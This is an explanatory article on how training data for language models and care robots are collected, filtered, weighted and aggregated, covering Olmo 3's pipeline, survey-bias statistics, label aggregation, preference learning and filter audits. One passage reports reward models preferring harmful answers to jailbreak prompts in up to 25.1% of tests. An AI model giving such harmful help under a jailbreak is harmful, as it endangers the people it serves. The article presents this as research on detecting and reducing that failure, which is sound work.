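# Data quality and bias in training data for language models and robots that interact with people

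## From recorded human behaviour to a trained system

Training data are the recorded examples from which a machine-learning system learns its behaviour. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, they consist mostly of text that people wrote for other purposes, plus smaller collections of sample answers and ratings. For a robot, they consist of videos of people working and recordings of robots controlled by people. Engineers choose the people, the recordings and the judgements. A program then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until that output resembles the examples. Nobody writes a rule such as "speak slowly to someone who is hard of hearing", so a system that does this learned it from something in the training data.

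An imagined robot in a care home shows how much depends on those choices. A resident in an armchair says, "Could you bring me the blue cup, please?" A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. A language model uses the text and a camera image to write a plan: go to the sideboard, pick up the blue cup, carry it to the armchair, set it down within reach. Another model turns each line into movements of the wheels, arm and fingers. Each part learned from a different set of records, and very few of those records come from care homes.

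Robots are beginning to enter the places where people receive care. The Japanese care operator Charm Care is investing ¥300 million in the startup donut robotics to bring humanoid robots into its care homes, according to a company press release, *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (APOC Wire, 2026). In New Hampshire, a robot called Robbie rolls into an ailing couple's living room several times a day, according to *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (Herald-Star, 2026).

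### From web text to a spoken reply

Most large text collections draw on Common Crawl, a series of monthly snapshots of the public web. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, stress that this is not a random sample. The crawler works outward from a list of starting addresses that contributors began in 2008. It favours wikis, news sites and blogs, and most of what it collects is in English and was written by a small, active minority of web users. These collections contain plenty of text about very old people by relatives, nurses and companies selling mobility aids, but little by very old people themselves. If the care-home robot's planner learned from such text, it may talk to the resident in the language that others use to write about people her age.

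The next stage is the pretraining filter, a word list or classifier that removes documents before training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model whose training data the Allen Institute for AI also published, so the losses at this stage are on record. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and everything that a language detector did not recognise as English, leaving 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced this to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each page by its resemblance to collections of chat and question-and-answer text, and the team sampled by topic and score. About 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty, went into training. Much of the rest was junk or duplication, but some of it was in another language.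 A model trained on this data may give a poor answer to a resident with dementia who slips back into the Polish of her childhood.

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Developers must choose how often each kind of text appears. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny trial models on different mixtures and used their test scores to predict the best mixture, which was heavy in science, mathematics and software. They let the highest-scoring pages appear up to seven times. The finished model beat its predecessor at mathematics and code but did slightly worse on general knowledge. A care-home planner trained on the same mixture could be strong at algebra but lack everyday knowledge,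 such as what a cup with a spout is for.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer requests, so developers train it further on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For the version of Olmo 3 meant for ordinary conversation, this step used about 2.15 million prompts. Other language models wrote many of the answers, and the team replaced those from older models with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A model trained on such answers can pick up the habits of the model that wrote them. If nearly all the examples give an answer immediately and hardly any include a clarifying question, the robot that finds two blue cups on the sideboard will take one without asking which was meant.

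The next kind of data is preference data, which records which of several answers a person, called an annotator or rater, preferred. The pool of raters can be narrow. Ziems and colleagues report that 89.1% of the volunteers in the open project OpenAssistant identified as male and that their median age was 26. Sometimes there is no human rater. For many of Olmo 3's pairs, the developers counted a large model's answer as preferred and a small model's as rejected. Large models also write longer answers, so training on these pairs favoured length as well as quality, and the developers had to cap the difference in length at 100 tokens in the conversational part of the data.

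Developers can use these comparisons in two ways. One is to train a reward model, which scores answers so that the preferred ones come out higher. This usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. The language model then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts it towards those with high scores. The other way, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses no reward model. *Users as Annotators* (2025) explains that DPO makes the preferred answer in each recorded pair more probable and the rejected one less probable. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that DPO needs no new answers during training.

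Suppose no pair in the data involves a resident who refuses help. A reward model will still score the robot's replies to her by extrapolating from other cases, and training will push the robot towards replies that score well. With DPO, how the robot treats her also depends on what carries over from unrelated pairs.

### From filmed hands to a moving arm

The web contains very little data that a robot arm could copy directly. Robots learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a task done by a person or by a robot under human control. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes a typical robot demonstration as containing camera images, the sequence of actions and an instruction in words that states the goal.

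Film of people is the cheaper kind of training data. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) includes first-person footage, which makes up 6% of its training mixture, because people handle far more kinds of objects in far more places than robots do. Film contains no motor commands, so the developers represent the hands with 32 numbers at every time step, six for the motion of each wrist and ten for the shape of each hand. Other teams rely on such footage much more, as in *HuGe* (2026), which centres the training of a humanoid robot on it and uses robot data mainly to adapt the result to the machine's body. Who wore the camera therefore matters. Fit adults meet halfway when they pass each other a cup, but a resident with a weak grip may not reach at all, and a robot trained only on footage of fit adults could let go too soon.

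Teleoperation, the remote control of a robot by a person, records the motor commands themselves, but it is slow. Kadam and Parsa (2026) report in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that π0, a well-known model, used about 10,000 hours of robot data, and that NVIDIA's more recent GR00T N1.7 used 20,000 hours of human video. They also found that a large share of papers report the amount of training data in incompatible units or not at all. The place and angle of recording matter as much as the hours. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanoid Factors* that many manipulation methods often fail when the camera's view differs from the one in training. If the operators kept the robot's head level, the robot may not recognise the cup once its head tilts towards the resident.

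Engineers use demonstrations to train a policy, the learned rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to reduce the difference between its action and the demonstrator's at each recorded moment. Skilled operators rarely drift off target, so the data contain few images of, for example, a gripper two centimetres out of place. A policy that does drift therefore receives an unfamiliar image, makes a slightly larger error and drifts further. Most recent models for handling objects predict a sequence of future actions at once, which reduces this compounding of errors, according to Kadam and Parsa. The data still lack examples of recovering from drift, which someone has to record.

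A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually build one by further training a model already trained on web pictures and text, using operators' demonstrations. The web training lets the model connect the words "blue cup" with an object that no operator ever handled, but the model also inherits errors from the web data.

Many systems use a language model as the planner. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu) presents a Google model that converses with people, plans tasks of several steps and leaves the movement to a separate vision-language-action model. According to its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026), it can take text, images, video or sound as input and outputs only text. The planner and the movement model learn from different sets of data, which may not match. The planner can easily produce the line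 "hold the cup while she drinks" from what it learned from web text. If no demonstration shows a cup held to someone's lips, the movement model will still output some movement, because plain behaviour cloning does not teach it to stop and report that it lacks the skill.

### What can be wrong with the data

Data quality is fitness for a particular use, so a claim that a dataset is "high-quality" is incomplete unless it names the use. A thousand hours of sharp, well-lit film of office workers at their desks may be excellent data for an office robot and poor data for a care home robot. When Olmo 3's developers changed the tests that guided their choice of text mixture to stress question answering, mathematics or code, the procedure returned a different mixture each time. Whether recordings of failed attempts are useful depends on the training method. Under plain behaviour cloning, a policy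 trained on film of a dropped cup learns to drop cups. Some newer policies also receive a note on how well each attempt went, and Kadam and Parsa report that lower-quality recordings improve the result for one of them, π0.7.

Data can be unfit for several reasons, which call for different repairs. Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the people or situations in the data and those the system will serve. The speech recogniser has this problem if 2% of the voices in its training data belong to people over eighty, but nearly everyone in the home is over eighty. Gathering more recordings in the same way will not fix this, but engineers can give the 2% more weight in training. Coverage is whether the data contain any examples of a group, situation or kind of answer. If nobody in the recordings has slurred speech after a stroke, there are no examples to reweight, and engineers have to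 record people who do.

Recording errors come from the equipment. A microphone may cut off the start of quiet sentences, or the clock in a robot's arm may lag behind the camera, so that the policy learns to close the gripper late. Labelling errors come from the person who describes the recording, who might type "blue cap" when the speaker clearly said "blue cup". Either kind of error can affect some groups more than others. If quiet speakers are mostly frail, a faulty microphone harms the same people as a sample with too few frail people would.

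Human label variation is disagreement between annotators that comes from ambiguity or differing views rather than mistakes. Suppose the resident says she will fetch the cup herself. One careful annotator might prefer the reply that lets her, while another prefers the reply that offers an arm. Both understand the scene, but they weigh independence and the risk of a fall differently, as do families and nurses. Training usually needs a single signal, so developers combine the labels using a rule such as majority vote or averaging, a step called aggregation.

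An annotator's mistake can be very hard to tell apart from a real difference in interpretation. For example, five annotators might read a transcript in which the robot offers to carry a tray and the resident replies, "Oh, don't trouble yourself." Four mark this as a refusal and one marks it as acceptance. The fifth may have clicked in haste, or she may have grown up among people who politely turn down every offer once and expect to hear it again. The stored label is the same in both cases. The developer can show her the item again a week later, ask for her reason, or check whether annotators of similar background agree with her. If she changes her label on a second look, the first was probably a slip, but if she keeps it, she may still have misread the line.

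Rules for cleaning annotation data tend to assume in advance which answers are right. In *Users as Annotators*, keeping only the 80% of raters who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's average reward by more than 10%. Those raters were simulated, however, and a reward model played the fully attentive user, so any disagreement with it counted as inattention. Among real people, the same filter might also remove attentive annotators whose preferences differ.

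### Reliability, performance gaps and two senses of "bias"

Reliability is how consistently a system does its stated job under the conditions of its use. A robot that delivers a cup safely in 98 of 100 trials by day and 80 of 100 at dusk is reliable by day but less so at dusk. A performance gap is the difference in error rate or quality of service between two groups of people. Ziems and colleagues call such gaps "quality-of-service harms".

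If a speech recogniser misses 5 words in 100 for one group of residents and 15 in 100 for another, the performance gap is 10 words in 100, and the second group's error rate is three times the first's. An average can hide this gap. If nine tenths of the test recordings come from the first group, the overall figure is 6 in 100, which looks fine. The gap is wider for whole requests. If misses fell independently, the recogniser would catch every word of the eight-word request at the start of this section about 66% of the time for the first group and 27% for the second. These figures are rough, because real misses tend to cluster and the planner can fill in some missing words. A recogniser that missed 15 words in 100 for everyone would have no performance gap but would still be unreliable.

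The word "bias" has two senses. In statistics, it means a systematic deviation of data or an estimate from what they represent, whether or not it harms anyone. In moral and legal argument, it means unfair treatment of people. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Suppose a complete and accurate record of every call bell in a country's care homes showed that, for equally urgent calls, staff took an average of two minutes to reach residents who spoke the national language well and six minutes to reach those who did not. The record would have no statistical bias as a sample of what staff do, but a robot that learned from it which bell to answer first would unfairly keep the second group waiting.

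Conversely, a developer may deliberately make a dataset statistically biased to treat people fairly. For example, a developer who expects one in twenty of a home's residents to have slurred speech may record enough such speakers to make up a quarter of the dataset.

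## What statistical theory predicts about skewed samples and merged judgements

Developers who suspect that a dataset under-represents some people usually collect more data or give the scarce records extra weight. When annotators disagree about a label, developers usually ask several of them and merge their answers. Each of these practices has predictable effects on the trained system, and short calculations can show most of them.

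### Why a large sample can still be wrong

Suppose a region has a million older people, and exactly half of them want a care robot to ask before it touches them. A company surveys all of them online and 10,000 reply. Those who want the robot to ask are slightly more likely to reply (1.05%, against 0.95% of the others), so the company hears from 5,250 people on one side and 4,750 on the other, and reports 52.5%. The textbook margin of error for 10,000 answers is about one percentage point either way, so the company is confident that the true figure lies between 51.5% and 53.5%, a range that excludes the actual figure of 50%.

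Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that any such error is the product of three quantities:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the data, 0.01 in the example. The standard deviation σ measures how much answers vary across the population, and is 0.5 for an evenly split yes-or-no question. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether a person is in the data and that person's answer. In the example ρ is 0.005, which most researchers would consider negligible, and the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. The identity follows from algebra, so it holds however the data were collected, provided the recorded answers are true.

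Meng also shows that a simple random sample of approximately f/((1 − f)ρ²) people would be equally inaccurate on average. Here that is 404 people, so the company learns no more from the 10,000 volunteers than it would from about 400 people chosen at random.

That formula uses the fraction of people recorded, not the number. If 1% of the 231 million eligible American voters answered a poll with the same correlation, the pollster would have 2.3 million answers but an effective sample of 404. The correlation is realistic, since Meng estimated about −0.005 for people's willingness to report a vote for Donald Trump in a large survey of the 2016 presidential election. Random selection avoids the problem because it makes ρ shrink as the population grows, to around 0.001 for a million people and 0.00007 for 231 million. Nothing makes ρ shrink this way when people select themselves, yet the textbook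 margin of error still narrows as the sample grows. Meng warns that more data can therefore make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

Collecting more data by the same route does not help much. If the company doubles its responses to 20,000 and the keener people remain keener by the same proportion, it still reports 52.5%. A larger dataset does help once it covers most of the population. Meng compares a government register covering 80% of people with a 1% survey to which 60% respond, and finds that the register gives the better average unless its data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's.

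American surveys of COVID-19 vaccination allowed an unusually clear test of survey accuracy because health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count. By mid-May 2021, a survey that recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week overestimated first-dose uptake by 17 percentage points. In April, its estimate was only about as accurate as one expected from a random sample of fewer than ten people. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high in mid-May. An online panel run by the polling company Ipsos, with about 1,000 people per wave, was off by 4.2 points at that date, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

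Recruitment explains some of this. Ipsos invited people by post and supplied tablets and internet access to panel members who had none. In the Facebook survey, people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of the weighted sample but 39% of American adults, and they were less likely to have had the vaccine. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to these findings, objects that Meng's framework leaves out survey errors other than sampling bias, such as people misreading a question, and that it can't be used to judge whether a survey is good for tracking trends. The objection about misreading is fair, since Meng's framework assumes that the answers are true. The objection about trends is weaker in this case, because both large surveys had been only a few points out in January and so also got the change between January and May wrong.

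Meng's identity for surveys partly applies to training a language model, because a model that learns how often people answer a question one way or the other learns the frequency in its data. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a theoretical paper about models that learn from passively collected social data, reaches a conclusion similar to Meng's, that quantity is a very inefficient substitute for sound sampling. The identity does not cover everything a model does, such as the compounding of small errors in behaviour cloning.

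A dataset also contains no information about its own data defect correlation, because it includes no one who was left out. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes the same point about surveys, where estimating the correlation requires an outside benchmark. Such a benchmark existed for vaccine doses, but there generally is none for care-home residents' opinions about robots. Without one, a developer can only try plausible values of ρ and see how much the answer changes.

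### What weights can and cannot repair

If the developer knows which groups are scarce, the obvious fix is to weight the data. For example, if 900 of 1,000 voice recordings come from people under eighty and 100 from people over eighty, and the two groups should count equally, each recording of a younger speaker gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each recording of an older speaker gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5.

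This removes a real distortion. If the speech recogniser has the error rates of the earlier example, and the older speakers are the group it serves worse, weighting moves the average from a flattering 6 words in 100 to the correct 10. The price is precision. Statisticians commonly measure it with the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

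1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

With the unrounded weight, 5/9, the result is exactly 360. If answers vary equally within both groups, the weighted average is as uncertain as one from 360 equally weighted recordings, so 180 recordings from each group would have given the same precision. The hundred older speakers now account for half of the weighted average, and an error in one of their transcripts shifts it nine times as much as the same error in the other group.

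This effective size covers only random error. Meng's effective size of 404 for the 10,000 volunteers also included the error from selection, and weighting can leave much of that error in place. Weighting works if the older people in the recordings speak like the older people who are missing. If the hundred speakers were all fit enough to travel to a studio, a weight of 5 would count the fit over-eighties more heavily but add no data from those who cannot leave their beds. Meng extended the identity to weighted data and found that uneven weights magnify the error from any selection that remains. With the weights above, the same remaining correlation would produce an error about 1.7 times as large as it would with equal weights.

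The Census Bureau's vaccine survey shows how much bias can remain after weighting. Bradley and colleagues report that the Bureau weighted the answers by age, sex, state, race and education, so the weighted sample matched the country on education almost exactly. The survey still overestimated vaccine uptake by 14 percentage points. Either the people who answered differed from people in the same categories who did not, or the survey had some other fault that weighting on these traits could not correct.

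Weighting cannot correct for a group with no records, because there is nothing to multiply. Suppose 20% of a home's residents have slurred speech and are missing from a survey, and 60% of the other residents want the robot to speak first. The share of all residents who want this could be anywhere from 48%, if nobody with slurred speech does, to 68%, if all of them do. More answers from the other residents would not narrow that range. A trained model may extrapolate well to the missing residents, but the data cannot show whether it does.

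Developers can weight raters as well as recordings, which is the idea behind sortition-weighted training, but weights cannot help a group that has no raters.

### Majority votes and the search for one true label

Even a representative set of annotators can produce a skewed dataset if the developer merges their labels by majority vote. Suppose 30% of people find a certain reply offensive. If one person chosen at random labels it, the label will be "offensive" 30% of the time. If three people label it and the majority decides, the probability is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. The more annotators the developer pays to label each reply, the rarer the minority's view becomes in the data, with the probability falling to 16.3% for five people and about 8% for eleven.

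The same calculation gives a much better result if the 30% are mistakes. Suppose the reply contains a plain insult and each annotator has a 30% chance of missing it. Three annotators will then get the right answer by majority vote 78.4% of the time and five will get it 83.7% of the time, so extra annotators are worth paying for. Majority voting suppresses the minority's answers whether they come from carelessness or from a different point of view.

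Storing the share of annotators who chose each label preserves their disagreement. Over many such replies, the stored values will average 0.3 regardless of how many people the developer asks. But the disagreement is lost again if a later stage of training treats every value below 0.5 as inoffensive.

A narrow pool of annotators makes this worse. If only 10% of annotators find the reply offensive, compared with 30% of users, a majority vote of three annotators will flag it 2.8% of the time. Sampling bias causes the drop from 30% to 10%, and aggregation causes the drop from 10% to 2.8%.

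A more refined way of merging labels gives more weight to better annotators. The classic example is the Dawid–Skene model of 1979. According to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018), it was the first model for estimating annotators' ability from their labels. It assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each annotator has a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, that gives the chance of each possible answer for each true label. For example, an annotator might recognise 95% of insults but also wrongly label 10% of harmless replies as insults.

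The developer could estimate these tables by counting if the true labels were known, and the tables would make the true labels easy to estimate. Because both are unknown, a program estimates them in turn. It starts with a guess at the labels, often the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each annotator's table. Then it uses the tables to calculate how probable each label is for each item, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

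The merged judgement is a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out. In the simplest version, with two equally common labels and annotators who are equally accurate on both, the vote of an annotator who is right with probability p has weight log(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one annotator with 90% accuracy outvotes five with 60%. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that the error rate becomes exponentially small when the assumptions hold.

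The Dawid–Skene model can mislead when there is no single true label. For example, ten annotators might check 100 replies for offensive content. All ten flag 20 plain insults, the same three flag 20 jokes about old age, and nobody flags the other 60 replies. The program starts from the majority vote, which counts the jokes as harmless. It then calculates that the three annotators wrongly flagged 20 of 80 harmless replies, a false-alarm rate of 25%, while the other seven appear to have made no mistakes. On the next pass, it estimates a probability of almost 100% that the jokes are harmless. A plain tally would have recorded that 30% of annotators objected to them. The model's estimates instead make those three look like poor workers, and a company might stop hiring them.

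Two other assumptions are fragile. *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) states the first, that an annotator's chance of error depends on the true label but not on the particular item. This is false for someone who is excellent at judging slang from her own region but poor at judging slang from elsewhere. The second is that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. Seven people of the same age and background may all make the same mistake, and the model would count their agreement as seven separate pieces of evidence.

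Language models now do some of this labelling, and the independence of their errors is also doubtful, because models that learned from much the same text may well make the same mistakes. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid–Skene method to merge the labels of two language-model classifiers, assuming that their errors were independent. The study sensibly anchored the procedure with 400 labels from people, so the program did not have to start from the classifiers' agreement alone.

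The 2013 proof comes with a warning that the Dawid–Skene estimator is sensitive to a false model, whereas majority voting is robust, so majority voting can be safer even though it is cruder. In the jokes example, though, both would give the same label, which would leave out the judgement of three people in ten.

### How preference training counts votes

When people compare answers, nobody has to declare that one answer is true, but the developer must still choose how to combine the comparisons. Most reward models are based on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each answer a single score and so cannot represent differences in how people would score the same answer.

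Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what training does when people differ in ways that the data do not record. They call the missing information hidden context, which may be the rater's identity, mood or income, or the instructions the rater had in mind. They proved that the trained scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

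This is because the program finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number of wins. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the answer that won most often must have the highest score, regardless of which answers it beat.

When the resident says she will fetch the cup herself, the robot could let her go (A), walk beside her (B), or fetch the cup for her (C). Suppose 60% of raters put independence first and rank the answers A, B, C, while the other 40% worry about a fall and rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, so its Borda count, the average of its shares against the other two answers, is 0.6. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its count is 0.7, and C's is 0.2. B has the highest count, so the robot learns to walk beside her, although most raters would rather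 it let her go. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same arithmetic with five people choosing between three colours.

The fitted scores themselves show what has gone wrong. B ends up 0.31 points above A, and A 1.24 points above C. From those scores the model makes these predictions:

| Comparison | Share of raters who prefer it | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
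| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages, so the model gets every percentage wrong and reverses the preference between A and B. More data of the same kind would not change this.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can then turn a small gap into a large difference in behaviour. Developers normally penalise the language model for drifting from its starting point. Under the standard formula, the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If A and B start out equally likely and λ is 0.1, the gap of 0.31 makes B about 21 times as likely as A.

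B may not be the wrong answer, since nobody ranks it last and some people would call it a sensible compromise. Suppose each person's satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and the 60% who favour independence rate A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the others rate A at 0 and B at 1. Then B averages 0.94 and A only 0.6. If those who favour independence instead find B humiliating and rate it at 0.1, B's average falls to 0.46 and A is better. Both groups still rank the answers in the same order, so error-free comparisons can't distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover the order of average satisfaction. They also found that the trained order does match the average if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer and are independent from one answer to the next.

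Their example of the damage is a chatbot that advises school pupils on college admission. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Training on their preferences teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a little time, but a poor student who doesn't learn about the grant may be unable to afford college.

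The Borda winner can also depend on an option that hardly anyone wants. Without C, A wins by 60% to 40%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding similar options can also change the winner. The developer who picks the candidate answers therefore has some control over the result, perhaps without knowing it. Raters also have some control. If the 60% pretend that B is the worst answer and rank A, C, B, the counts become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, so A wins.

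Hidden context can arise even among similar people if they judge by different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a public dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on this data and tested them on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of cases, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both halves. They then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Judging answers by the low end of that range cut the 25.1% figure to 13.4%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. These tests covered reward models, not finished chatbots, but they show that pooled comparisons retain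 information about disagreement that a developer can use.

The Borda result assumes that training can give every answer whatever score fits best. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward models that must compute the score as a weighted sum of fixed features, such as length or politeness, and shows that they cannot reproduce the Borda count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a worse failure, in which two answers are almost identical and every voter prefers the same one, but standard training ranks the other higher because the scores must also fit the rest of the data. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preference less often than standard training does, on both artificial and real preference data.

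### How much satisfaction the votes can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) quantifies how bad the outcome can be when comparisons do not reveal how strongly people feel. The measure, called distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction that any model could achieve to the average that the trained model achieves. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case users get half the average satisfaction that was possible.

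They assume that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, with satisfaction between 0 and 1 and a parameter β that sets how reliably choices follow satisfaction. At β = 5, a user who rates one answer 0.2 above another picks it 73% of the time, and one who rates it a full point higher picks it more than 99% of the time. This noise is useful because how often an answer is chosen gives an imperfect indication of how strongly it is preferred. But if a small minority cares enormously about one answer and a large majority very slightly prefers anything else, then with the right group sizes every comparison comes out at 50%, and no method can tell which answer the minority needs.

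From this example Gölz and colleagues derive a limit for every method that gets one comparison from each user. With many possible answers, none can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

which is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. In the latter case no method can promise more than about 39% of the best possible average. One method reaches this limit. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in head-to-head comparisons, so in the example of the cup it would let the resident go. The standard route through a reward model, and DPO with it, has a distortion of at least roughly β when β is large. Gölz and colleagues could show only that it grows no faster than β². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, have since brought the ceiling for the Borda count down to twice the limit above,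 or 5.07 at β = 5.

These figures assume that the trained model can choose any answer. Gölz and colleagues found cases in which the distortion of standard training grows exponentially with β when the model has to stay close to its starting point. In their construction, raters mostly compare answers with one popular option that the starting model almost never produces. The scores are accurate for comparisons with that option but misleading for the two answers the model can actually give. Nash learning's guarantee still holds in such cases.

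Haghtalab has since co-written a partial defence of the standard method with Oko, Ulichney and others. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, whose subtitle calls the method "a decent utilitarian aligner", analyses training with a cap on the rewards. It concentrates on the mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the model gives before this training. Developers can reduce this mismatch by asking raters to compare the model's own answers. The exponential bound is best read as a warning about badly matched data, not as a prediction of what a typical chatbot will do.

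A good average can also hide a badly served group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person, trained several methods on them, and measured distortion in six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. For the worst-off group, average distortion was 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 when the coffees were served at random. Training on everyone's preferences raised the overall average but left several groups worse off than random serving would have. A method that accounts for each user's groups reduced the worst-off group's distortion to 1.08.

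That method requires information about which groups a user belongs to, both in training and in use, and people may not want to share this with a robot. Preference training is also limited by coverage, as weighting is, because the method's guarantee weakens as the number of sampled users from a group falls, and a group with no sampled users has no guarantee.

Real preference data break several assumptions behind these theorems. People's choices can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can represent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such circles to people attending to different qualities in different comparisons. It also reports that identifying the types of annotator in the pool requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices. Asking each rater to rank three answers, and recording who ranked what, would therefore be worth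 some extra cost. In addition, many of the pairs in Olmo 3's data received no human votes.

The assumption that matters most for the care home is that the raters are a random sample of the users. In the example of the cup, the Borda count selects A only if more than two thirds of raters put independence first. Suppose 70% of the residents do. If the residents rate the answers, the robot will learn to let her go. If the developer instead hires younger raters, of whom 60% put independence first, the robot will learn to walk beside her. A majority prefers A in both groups, but the ten-point sampling bias changes what the robot does.

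## Audits of text collections: whose writing is kept or removed

Before raters compare any answers, pretraining filters have already removed most of the text a language model could have learned from, and they remove more of some people's writing than of others'. Auditors can rerun published filters on a sample of web pages and count what is removed, but many developers don't publish theirs. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe their filtering only in general terms, if at all.

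### How a filter decides

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) includes an audit of filters, with a sentence from Common Crawl that can show how the common kinds of filter differ. The sentence describes how people examining a wart scrape off a little rough skin to make tiny blood clots visible.

The simplest filter is a word list. The best-known list, which Google used for a 2019 collection of web text called C4, consists largely of sexual terms. The filter removes any text that contains a listed word, whatever the context. For example, it would remove a warning that sex can spread some kinds of wart, because "sex" is on the list.

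A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. It estimates the probability that a new text is abusive, and the developer removes texts that score above a threshold. The classifier used for Dolma, an open text collection, flagged the sentence about the wart. Simple classifiers like this add up evidence from individual words and phrases, so "blood" and "scrape" may have raised its score, though this is a guess.

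To build a quality classifier, a developer collects a reference set of text considered good, such as Wikipedia articles, and a set of ordinary web pages. A program turns each document into a list of numbers that summarises its content and style, and the classifier learns to tell the two sets apart. It then scores every page in the crawl by how closely it resembles the reference set, and the developer keeps, say, the top 10%. The wart sentence would probably score high if the reference set were answers to the public's questions, and low if it were pages of mathematics.

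A perplexity filter uses a small language model trained on reference text. Perplexity measures how poorly that model predicts a page. If the model gives the actual next word a probability of 1/50 on average (the geometric mean), the perplexity is 50. Developers discard pages with a perplexity above a chosen value. A model trained on encyclopedia articles would give "a tiny bit of the rough skin" a higher perplexity than "a small tissue sample", so the filter is more likely to remove the chatty version, although both report much the same fact.

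### Dialect and the C4 word list

Dodge and colleagues examined C4 in 2021 and found that its word list removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. According to Stranisci and colleagues, the same study reported that such lists also suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers. Ziems and colleagues cite Gururangan and colleagues (2022) for the point that developers' values enter a quality filter through how they define quality. Lucy and colleagues (2024) used people's descriptions of themselves on their websites to connect removed pages to the kinds of people behind them. Stranisci and Hardmeier credit them with showing that language filters can also exclude certain categories of people.

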